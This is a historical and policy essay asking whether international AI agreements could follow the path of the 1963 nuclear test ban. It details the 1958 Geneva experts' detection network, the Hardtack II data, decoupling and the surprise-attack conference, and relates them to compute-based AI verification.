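# Can AI Agreements Follow the Path of the Nuclear Test Ban?

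## The test-ban precedent and the argument about AI

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it five years after scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Some people who want international limits on artificial intelligence think they could be reached the same way, with scientists settling the technical questions first and a treaty following. Others think the two cases have little in common and that following the precedent could do harm.

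Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out. Many nuclear comparisons concern the race to build the bomb; the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The test ban is a different sort of precedent because the rivals agreed to stop doing something. The United States and China have not yet done that with AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the two countries' presidents ended a summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement.

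### The sequence, 1958 to 1963

- 1 July to 21 August 1958: a Western team of experts meets delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania in Geneva. They reach agreed conclusions on ways to detect tests, according to Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*.
- Late August 1958: President Eisenhower offers to stop testing for a year once treaty negotiations begin, provided the Soviet Union does not resume its own tests. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, accepts the proposed starting date.
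- 31 October 1958: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain open a conference on a treaty. McCone (1959), in *Testimony of John A. McCone on Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, reported on it to the Senate as chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission. By early November all three countries have stopped testing. This moratorium rests on no signed agreement.
- September 1961: the Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States follows within the month.
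- January 1962: the conference closes without a treaty.
- August 1963: the three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow.

### Checking a promise between rivals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". This involves collecting evidence and judging it. A state can collect a good deal of evidence from outside with its own satellites and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means. If those instruments leave doubt, the remaining option is on-site inspection, in which outsiders visit the place where they suspect a violation.

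The test-ban negotiators needed both instruments and inspections. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site, where they could also look at things unrelated to testing. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Each government had made a political judgement about how much of the doubt left by the instruments it could accept.

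People who write about AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification, as Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use. In arms control, states check whether other states are keeping an agreement. A test ban is an agreement of this kind, but talk of an "IAEA for AI" is mostly not about such agreements.

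States sometimes sign arms control agreements that they cannot check. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight of any kind. The study was a two-day research sprint, so its categories are rough, but the figure is far too large to be a coding error. It does not show whether states would sign such an agreement about a technology they believe is decisive.

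Talks can also be official or unofficial. Participants in official talks (Track I) represent their governments, and they include government-appointed technical experts. Unofficial dialogue (Track II) is between scientists or former officials who speak only for themselves. The Geneva experts of 1958 were official. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the secretary of state telling the American scientists before they left that their mission was purely technical, and that Washington would decide whether a detection system was good enough. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and which many people credit with some influence on the treaty, were unofficial. So was the Vienna meeting of American and Chinese nongovernment experts summarised in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). People who cite "the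 scientists" of the Cold War as a model for AI tend to mean Pugwash, though the Geneva experts were the ones with a government mandate.

### What there is to count in AI

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, computers repeatedly run text or other data through the model, measure how far off its output is, and adjust the parameters slightly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals.

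The totals are easy to estimate. If a language model uses all its parameters on every fragment of text, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per fragment. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion fragments therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months of continuous running. People who design AI agreements like this quantity because a large enough total implies a big building full of chips and a large electricity supply.

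An agreement could set a threshold, measured in FLOP, above which states must declare a training run or may not carry it out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Compute would then serve as a proxy for a model's dangerous capabilities, which are harder to measure than the number of operations used to train it.

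### The case for starting with the scientists

The hopeful argument starts from the premise that rivals will not accept limits on AI unless each can check the other. The Center for Humane Technology says distrust was also the biggest obstacle to nuclear agreements until engineers built the means to count warheads and enriched uranium. (That history may be oversimplified, given the 40% of agreements without oversight.) Checking methods take years to develop, and some of the steps cannot run in parallel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore concludes that the work must begin before anyone knows whether governments will want it. It also makes the bolder claim that good verification methods could be a catalyst for agreements. Politicians may come to want a limit once they know it can be checked.

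Scientists can do this work while their governments are still far from agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Pugwash as the example and urges AI researchers and arms control experts to "agree on a set of facts" and be open about where they disagree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading Chinese and Western AI scientists, has already tried something similar. In its 2024 statement from Venice, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the group asks for independent funds for safety and verification research that would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development, and for international teams to develop and stress-test the methods together.

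The technical part has nuclear precedents. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams tried out their measurements together. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Daley, who has no such product to sell, makes a similar point using the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI could not wait that long. Panda and McKeon also advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely.

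There is some reason to doubt the argument's assumption that scientists from rival countries will agree on the facts if left to their own discipline. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes American and Soviet scientists disagreeing along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data at a technical conference linked to the test-ban negotiations. The experts' independence is also open to some doubt. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, agrees that expert communities matter but notes that AI's experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

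### The case against the precedent

A nuclear test is a discrete event that releases energy other countries' instruments can detect. Sceptics say that AI offers nothing comparable to prohibit. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* draws the contrast with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships by weight: "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." A model's parameter count does not tell you what it can do, and from outside, a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. On this view, a binding agreement would put whoever honoured it at a disadvantage to whoever cheated, as the Biological Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a vast weapons programme. R Street supports talks with China, but wants them to produce hotlines and voluntary norms rather than enforceable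 limits.

The central claim, that compliance and violation look alike, is too strong. Much depends on what the agreement limits. R Street is probably right if the limit is on a capability or an algorithm, but a very large training run better fits Daley's description of thousands of linked chips that draw power, need cooling and come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley concedes, however, that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, so finding it does not show how it is being used. He also concedes that compute is not a permanent proxy for capability, since newer methods can add capabilities without a new training run.

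Other sceptics accept that verification might work but dispute the order of events. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that a shared perception of risk comes first. In his account, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and memories of the Second World War gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear, which led to agreements. He would exclude outsiders from the talks because "Non-governmental participation risks turning negotiations into seminars." There may also be too little time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to put into effect, but *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a president's serious moment with superintelligence will feel more like the thirteen days of the missile crisis. That prediction seems to help the hopeful side about as much as it hurts it, because a verification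 method would have to be developed before such a crisis began.

Many specialists take an intermediate view. More than sixty people working on nuclear, security and AI policy met in Washington in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes their view of the analogy as "informative and incomplete". Private companies drive AI, whereas states built and controlled nuclear weapons. The risks of AI are also uncertain and spread across civilian life, while the effects of a nuclear explosion are well understood. LaRoche and Panda (2026) add in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before pursuing international frameworks.

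The historian Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states drew that line through long negotiation. This partly answers the objection that nuclear technology came with clear lines and AI does not. The answer works well for reactors and enrichment, but less well for the test ban, because a nuclear test was fairly easy to define and the difficulty was detecting it.

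### What the 2025 review found

The fullest survey of this literature is by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or policy to derive lessons for AI, and kept 43. She sorts them by the problem they address:

- the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists first try to control it
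- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The criticisms Hatz collects are familiar. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Software is intangible, progress is fast, private firms lead, and there is no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Concern about verification recurs across the proposals for institutions and agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is one of the more optimistic works in the review. By Hatz's summary, Baker thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if efforts concentrate on chips and the methods are ready in time.

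Her main finding is that writers use the analogy in ways that don't require nuclear technology and AI to be closely alike. They borrow concepts, for example by adapting nuclear deterrence into a theory of how AI powers might restrain each other. They look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which by one account the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance. They also cite bold early nuclear proposals to make bold AI proposals respectable. Even differences between the technologies can be instructive, because they show which nuclear policies will not carry over to AI.

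This is a fair defence of the analogy in general, but it does not cover the test-ban argument. Anyone who says AI scientists should meet now because the Geneva experts met in 1958 is proposing to repeat a sequence, and Hatz accepts that this kind of direct transfer requires close similarity. Her review can't establish whether that similarity exists. She selected works that set out to draw nuclear lessons, so her sample is bound to include few people who think there are none, and the test ban is not among the treaties she discusses.

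### Three questions for every case

To find out whether AI agreements can follow the path of the nuclear test ban, we can compare the nuclear talks that led to a treaty, those that did not, and recent AI proposals and talks. We can compare them by asking the same three questions about each.

1. What would the agreement prohibit? It might be an act, such as an explosion in the atmosphere, a quantity above a threshold, or a red line, meaning an AI behaviour, use or capability that the parties declare unacceptable. What matters is whether both sides would recognise a violation if they saw one.
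2. Who could detect a violation, and with what error? A state might manage with its own instruments or might need to get inside the other's territory. Errors come in two kinds, the violation that nobody notices and the false alarm over something innocent, and a method that reduces one often increases the other.
3. What did the experts' talks change? A treaty that follows a meeting of scientists need not be the result of it, and in 1963 the missile crisis was less than a year old. The talks earn credit where one can point to something that governments later used, such as an agreed method or an estimate of error, and that they would otherwise have lacked.

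## The 1958 Conference of Experts: agreement on how to detect a test

The experts in Geneva knew what a test ban would prohibit, and took seven weeks to agree on how to detect a violation. Less than five months later, the American government announced that the most important part of their answer was wrong.

### The letters that led to Geneva

In December 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed to President Eisenhower that the nuclear powers stop testing for two or three years. Eisenhower would not accept a test ban without limits on producing nuclear weapons, and he suggested that technical groups from East and West discuss how to check such measures. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that American officials treated this correspondence mainly as a contest for public opinion. Their history draws on interviews with Eisenhower and most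 of the American scientists who took part.

By spring the contest was going badly for the United States. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to begin a large series of its own. Eisenhower called the Soviet move a gimmick and repeated his suggestion of technical talks, which his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought Moscow was very unlikely to accept. On 28 April the State Department sent a further letter, proposing technical studies for a test ban without the link to weapons production. It did not consult the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, and nobody worked out what the United States would do if the Soviet Union accepted.

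On 9 May Khrushchev, who had succeeded Bulganin, agreed to the conference of experts. He had argued earlier that experts could contribute nothing until the governments had agreed on the substance, and the events of 1959 gave his argument some support.

The two governments arranged the conference through an exchange of diplomatic notes, according to their covering letters in the United Nations' *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958). They also appointed the delegates, so the talks were official, though some sessions felt academic. The United States, Britain, France and Canada made up the Western team. The Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations mostly read out papers that the Soviet side seemed to have written.

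James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who was regarded as neutral on a test ban, led the Western team. American officials tried to balance the views of the other members. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb and an opponent of a ban, but withdrew the name when others objected. Officials would have had little reason to balance the members' opinions if the job had been purely technical, as Dulles had told the scientists it was.

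The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet team. It also included Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat who never spoke in a formal session but clearly had a strong influence on the Soviet position. The only diplomats on the American team were junior ones, who served as advisers.

### The detection methods

According to the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a monitoring network has to detect a signal against background noise and then identify what caused the signal. Most of the trouble in Geneva came from identification.

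**Sound.** An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave that instruments can record far beyond the range of hearing. Comparing when the wave reaches different posts shows where it came from. The experts agreed that enough posts could locate a one-kiloton explosion, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, up to an altitude of 30 or perhaps 50 kilometres. Sound travels so well in the ocean that even small underwater explosions can be detected 10,000 kilometres away. But meteors and volcanoes produce similar waves, so a suspicious sound has to be confirmed by another kind of evidence.

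Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, recalls that the Soviet scientists first claimed long ranges for this method, which they had worked out from theory. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and got much shorter ranges, which the Soviet side accepted with minor changes.

**Radioactive debris.** Debris takes days to arrive, but it is the only conclusive proof that an explosion was nuclear. Wind carries it away from the site, and ground posts or aircraft collect it for analysis. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect debris from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere within 5 to 20 days, though estimates of where it came from might be badly wrong. An aircraft could bring back a better sample in 2 to 5 days if its crew knew roughly where to look.

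The Soviet delegates resisted the use of aircraft for weeks, evidently because foreign flights over Soviet territory could also be used for spying. They eventually accepted flights by a country's own aircraft, on fixed routes, with foreign observers on board.

When a bomb is tested deep underground, the rock traps the debris and blocks the other signals, so only seismic waves get out. Earthquakes produce seismic waves too, and the experts relied on the direction of first motion to tell them apart. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so every seismic station first records a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so stations in some directions first record a push and others a pull.

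A clear pull at any station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake, not an explosion. A push at a few stations proves much less, because an earthquake could have caused that too, so the experts wanted at least five stations to get a strong signal from each event. Even then, the method can never prove that an event was a bomb.

The experts had experience of only one deep underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. A seismograph in Alaska, 2,350 miles away, recorded it, but the station's operators had advance notice and might not have picked out the signal otherwise. Investigators who knew exactly where the device had exploded still took more than two months to find radioactive material there.

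Gamma rays from an explosion at or above the surface create a sharp radio pulse that instruments can detect at great distances. Lightning also creates radio pulses, and beyond about 1,000 kilometres the two are hard to tell apart. The delegations argued almost to the end of the conference about whether a tester could suppress the pulse by shielding the gamma rays. One American cited a test where this had worked, but then had to admit that the device had exploded under 75 feet of earth.

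To detect explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres, the experts discussed looking for the flash and for the glow of the upper atmosphere, though clouds would hide both from observers on the ground. They also considered putting gamma-ray and neutron detectors on satellites. The first satellite had been launched less than a year earlier. Neither side offered any data from tests at such heights, and the experts made no recommendation on how to detect them.

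### The control system

A network combining these methods can detect smaller explosions if it has more posts. Somebody therefore had to decide how small an explosion mattered, which was not a question of physics.

Fedorov first proposed 100 to 110 posts. By Western estimates, this network would detect and identify 5% of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50% of five-kiloton ones and 90% of twenty-kiloton ones. Two American physicists then calculated that reaching 90% at one kiloton would take about 650 posts, which Fedorov made clear the Soviet Union would not accept. On 5 August the British physicist William Penney proposed a network of intermediate size, which relaxed the standard for identifying underground tests to five kilotons. Six days later both sides agreed to recommend a very similar network.

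The agreed text fills the 53 pages of the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). By Scoville's account and Jacobson and Stein's, its main provisions were:

- 160 to 170 posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships
- about 30 specialists at each post, with all four basic methods in use at every post on land
- posts about 1,000 kilometres apart where earthquakes are common, and up to 3,500 kilometres apart in quiet ocean areas
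- a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions down to one kiloton in the air and the open ocean
- underground, the ability to recognise about 90% of earthquakes as natural if their signals matched a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those that matched one kiloton

Scoville reckoned that 15 to 20 of the posts would stand on Soviet territory. The experts themselves named only continents.

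The 90% figure still left between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that the instruments could not distinguish from underground explosions of about five kilotons or more. The control organisation could send a team to inspect these. The inspectors would look for recent tunnels, excavations or test equipment, and if their suspicions were strong enough, they might drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought that random inspections of smaller events would also deter cheating below five kilotons. The experts left the rules for inspections vague, which left diplomats much to argue about later.

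The closing communiqué called the system workable and effective "with certain capabilities and limitations". Time magazine reported that the scientists had recommended a nearly trickproof system.

### The Hardtack II data

Before treaty talks opened on 31 October, the United States hurried through a last series of tests in Nevada, Hardtack II. Eight of the shots were underground, and two of these, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced good seismic records at many stations.

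Those records showed that seismologists had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. They had put it at 4.25, using stations whose readings turned out to be too high and leaving out three that had recorded nothing. The corrected figure was 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one full unit means a tenfold change in the movement of the ground, as the National Academies explain, so a drop of 0.19 means the waves were only about 65% as large as people had believed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that senior officials heard on 30 December 1958 that the signals were about 60% of the expected strength.

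An explosion of a given size therefore resembled a weaker earthquake than the experts had assumed, and weaker earthquakes are more common. The Americans estimated that about twice as many earthquakes matched any given explosion as the experts had thought. First motion was also harder to read, because it had to be three times the background noise to be reliable, and the experts had assumed twice. The doubling alone would only have turned 20 to 100 doubtful earthquakes into 40 to 200, so most of the increase came from the difficulty of reading first motion.

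A panel of scientists under Lloyd Berkner was already looking for ways to repair the system. Its instructions, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, were to do so without adding staffed posts. Jacobson and Stein reproduce its estimates of how many earthquakes on land would remain unidentified each year, worldwide:

| Basis of the estimate | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
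|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | no figure | no figure |
| Same network, using Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network with improved equipment and analysis | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The unimproved network worked only for explosions of at least 20 kilotons, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb. At that threshold, it left 60 earthquakes a year that it could not distinguish from explosions, about as many as the experts had promised at five kilotons.

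James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, expected the Soviet delegation to be suspicious at first and then to accept the data. He presented the data in Geneva on 5 January 1959, and the president's science advisers published a summary the same day. He offered no plan for repairing the system, and several people in the State Department believed the American agencies could not have agreed on a reasonable one.

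Tsarapkin, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to discuss the figures. He argued that the experts' report was the agreed basis of the talks and that scientific progress would make detection easier. He also accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. Wadsworth later wrote that the negotiations never fully recovered.

The Soviet Union did not let scientists from the two sides examine the data together until November 1959. The scientists disagreed, although the Americans had assumed that people with the same seismic records would reach the same conclusions. The Soviet scientists concluded from the Hardtack II records that fewer earthquakes would be mistaken for explosions than the experts had estimated in 1958.

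In the second week the delegations discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as describing different seismographs, and that each side had taken the report to mean the kind it used at home. The Americans quickly built an instrument to the Soviet specification, ran it next to one of their own in Oklahoma, and found it considerably worse at detecting first motion. The Soviet scientists still maintained that the Hardtack II readings were irrelevant because they came from the wrong instruments.

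### Decoupling

Better equipment could undo much of the damage from Hardtack II. A second problem was harder to fix, because it came from a method of cheating.

After the conference, Teller asked scientists at his laboratory and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to think of ways to hide a test from the proposed network. Several of their ideas were fanciful. The one that survived came from Albert Latter of RAND, who calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a very large underground cavity.

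Underground explosions normally send out strong seismic waves because they are tamped, meaning there is little or no space between the device and the rock. The blast crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas has room to expand, and the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back into shape. Much less of the energy then leaves as seismic waves. Hans Bethe, one of the leading American physicists at Geneva and a supporter of a ban, had given a paper there arguing that such muffling was impossible. He accepted Latter's theory when he saw it.

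Suppose a country wants to test a 10-kiloton device. A tamped explosion of that size would be well above the five-kiloton standard. According to Latter's theory, the tester could reduce the signal by a factor of 300 by using a spherical cavity 3,000 feet down and 360 feet (110 metres) across. If the seismic signal is roughly proportional to yield, the explosion would produce about the same signal as a tamped one of 33 tons (10,000 ÷ 300).

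A 1966 experiment gave a smaller factor. The United States fired a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the signal fell by a factor of about 70. At that factor, the same 10-kiloton test would look like 10,000 ÷ 70, or about 140 tons. Both results are far below one kiloton, so the correction doesn't change whether this test could escape the 1958 network. But it lowers the largest test that a cheat could disguise as one kiloton from 300 kilotons to about 70.

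Either would need an enormous cavity. The cavity for 10 kilotons has a volume of about 700,000 cubic metres, and the volume required rises in proportion to the yield. In 1959, many scientists doubted that anyone could dig even the 10-kiloton cavity, or would pay for it.

The public heard little of this at the time. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, Berkner quotes his panel's conclusion that a suitably designed chamber could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". By then Latter had given the panel a factor of 300, and Bethe had suggested 700. Jacobson and Stein call the published number grossly misleading, which seems fair, even if caution about an untested theory partly explains why it was so low.

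The decoupling theory stayed secret until late 1959, partly for fear of teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Opponents of a ban who were mainly worried about decoupling had to argue in public about Hardtack II instead, and supporters could not respond to the decoupling objection because they had not heard it.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the Soviet scientists at the meeting in late 1959. Bethe found this embarrassing, since it implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists tried to refute the theory, then accepted it but objected that nobody had shown it would work in practice. British experiments with small TNT charges in cavities tended to support the theory, but no one had yet tested it with a nuclear device.

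### What the experts had settled

Scoville thought the conference had found real common ground. He had worked for the Western delegation, so he was not a neutral judge. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* also lists him as the Central Intelligence Agency's member of the panel that had studied test detection for the White House earlier in 1958. But he could point to real Soviet concessions, including observers on sampling flights, posts on Soviet soil and the principle of on-site inspection. Many of the Americans had gone to Geneva suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a ban it could secretly evade. Scoville says that every Western colleague he discussed it with had changed their mind by the end.

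One of his arguments is weak. He took the Soviet delegates' wish for a network sensitive enough for one-kiloton tests as a sign of good faith, because a cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. But they wanted to achieve this with about 100 posts, which by Western estimates would have failed to identify 95% of such tests underground, so they gave up nothing by asking for it. He did better in predicting that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught in a secret test. It resumed testing openly in 1961.

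Jacobson and Stein give more weight to politics, arguing that the US government left the scientists to make a political decision without telling them it was one. Dulles had said publicly that the experts might report, for example, a 75% chance of catching a violation. Scientists could estimate that chance, but whether 75% was enough depended on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how much a ban would be worth to the United States. The government had not decided either question. When Bethe presented the White House panel's findings to the National Security Council in April 1958, the members spent about five of their forty-five minutes on detection.

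Fisk seems to have noticed the problem in time to act on it. After Penney's proposal, he tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the network would be an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. He also suggested describing all three networks in the report, with the strengths and limits of each, so that the governments could choose. Fedorov insisted on a single network, and the Western side gave way. After that, the five-kiloton standard looked like a scientific finding, although it was a compromise between networks of 100 and 650 posts.

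In their paper for the December 1958 meeting, the president's science advisers wrote that a judgement of how far the system would deter cheating "cannot be made on technical grounds alone". They thought a threshold for underground tests might lie anywhere between 1 and 20 kilotons, depending on what the government wanted from a treaty and how much risk it would accept.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist at the 1959 meeting, told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said the uncertainty about how many occurred in the Soviet Union was considerably larger than the entire correction based on Hardtack II, which the two governments had spent a year arguing about.

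For underground tests, the political reading is better. The experts had data from one explosion and no instructions about risk, and they produced a number that both governments treated as more certain than it was. They had been more careful about high-altitude tests, for which they had no test data to share and recommended no system. Jacobson and Stein point out that the difference between the two cases was the data from that one underground explosion.

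In *Scientific Aspects of The Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Frank Press describes the talks as an attempt by scientists to lay a foundation on which diplomats could build. For tests in the atmosphere, they succeeded. The best evidence is a letter from the Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a test ban as a measure on its own. In the letter, which officials had before them at the December meeting, the Commission judged the experts' proposals adequate for controlling atmospheric tests and recommended negotiating a ban on those first. Neither the Hardtack II data nor decoupling had affected that part of the experts' report.

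## The 1958 Surprise Attack Conference: experts without an agreed subject

Less than three months after the Conference of Experts finished its report on detecting nuclear tests, a second East-West conference of experts, on surprise attack, opened in Geneva. Ten countries took part from 10 November to 18 December 1958, and they adjourned without agreeing on an agenda. The second conference can serve as a rough control for the first because the same blocs met in the same city in the same year. Unlike the experts at the first conference, who knew what a nuclear test was, the two sides at the second disagreed about what they were there to study.

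### The fear of surprise attack

In the 1950s a country could lose most of its nuclear bombers before they left the ground. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85% of the American B-47 bombers that would move to overseas bases before a war (Colby and Gerson, *Strategic Stability*, 2013). Protecting the bombers would take years, so in the meantime the United States planned to launch them as soon as it had good evidence that an attack was coming.

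In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against nuclear-armed American flights over the Arctic. He said that meteors also showed up on Soviet radar. If Soviet bombers took off in response, the two formations might see each other over the Arctic and each conclude that the other was attacking.

Both governments recognized the problem, but they had already disagreed about inspection as a remedy. In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to take aerial photographs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because a country could use such information to plan a surprise attack. In the summer of 1958, after several letters, the two governments agreed to have experts study the question.

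### The American preparations

The White House, the State Department and the Pentagon set up a group under the chemist George Kistiakowsky to prepare for "discussions (not negotiations)" with Soviet experts, in the words of its instructions. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force was a member, so it was not a group of disarmament advocates. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) reported on 15 August, while the test-detection experts were still at work in Geneva.

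Its members began by noting that every offensive military operation, from a border raid to a thermonuclear attack, has an element of surprise. They chose to concentrate on a massive thermonuclear attack by bombers and missiles together. They concluded that observation alone would give very little protection against such an attack. Observers might notice bombers getting ready, but missiles would give much less warning, and even unlimited inspection would not be decisive. Inspection would be more useful for preventing an accidental war, because it would help each side judge what the other's movements meant.

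Limits on the number of missiles looked more promising, because an attack with fewer missiles would achieve less, but checking them would require unrestricted access on the ground and from the air. The group was less keen on rules to make missiles slower to launch, because such rules would be extremely complicated to monitor and would favour whoever broke them.

Nearly three months before the conference opened, this group of government experts therefore warned that the talks were unlikely to deal effectively with surprise attack unless they went beyond inspection. It also pointed out that Soviet proposals had emphasized arms limits more than inspection, while the United States had generally treated the subject as inspection only.

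The warning started an argument in Washington. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (1958), addressed to the president's science adviser, reported that the State Department wanted the delegation to be able to discuss arms limits but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not. In private, officers cited the test-ban talks. They had been assured that those talks were purely technical too, but the experts' success then pushed the United States into suspending tests with no inspection system in place.

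When senior officials met to settle the matter, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that any discussion of limits would let the Soviet delegates bring up all their old proposals, such as "ban the bomb". Killian answered that every technical analysis he had seen found little value in more inspection where missiles were concerned. According to the State Department minutes, the officials thought they might have found a compromise and sent the instructions away for redrafting. The arms limits were dropped, and in the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959), the delegation's missile specialists say they had been barred from discussing them.

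The Western side was not ready either. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles and President's Special Assistant* records Dulles's doubt that the United States would be prepared by the beginning of November. The United States did not yet have a firm position of its own and was even further from agreeing on one with its allies.

### Five weeks in Geneva

The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy sat on one side, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania on the other. Vasily Kuznetsov, the first deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet team, whereas a geophysicist had led it in the summer. TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) lists 19 Eastern delegates, of whom 11 held military rank.

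The Western delegations wanted to study instruments and methods of inspection and write a technical report for their governments. The Soviet government said in a note on the opening day that it was useless to consider surprise attack without steps towards disarmament. In his opening speech, Kuznetsov called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, an end to military bases on foreign territory and cuts in conventional forces. Moscow radio noted that the chief American delegate, William Foster, insisted on talking about "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, where the Soviet side said "preventing".

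Soviet delegates argued that the Western measures could at best warn of an imminent attack. The delegates wanted to make an attack impossible, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany.

The Soviet Union was willing to accept control posts at railway junctions, large ports and important highways if they were combined with disarmament steps. It also offered aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two blocs in Europe, and over part of the Soviet Far East in return for an equivalent part of the United States. It would allow photography of both countries in full only in the last stage of disarmament.

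The Soviet criticism of inspection was close to what Kistiakowsky's group had told its own government in August. Kistiakowsky went to Geneva as a delegate and came back even more sceptical. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he says the scientists and military men on the American team had come to see inspection combined with arms limits as the only fruitful approach. Under such limits, inspectors would have plenty of time to check whether forces had stayed at the agreed level, and nobody's safety would depend on split-second warning.

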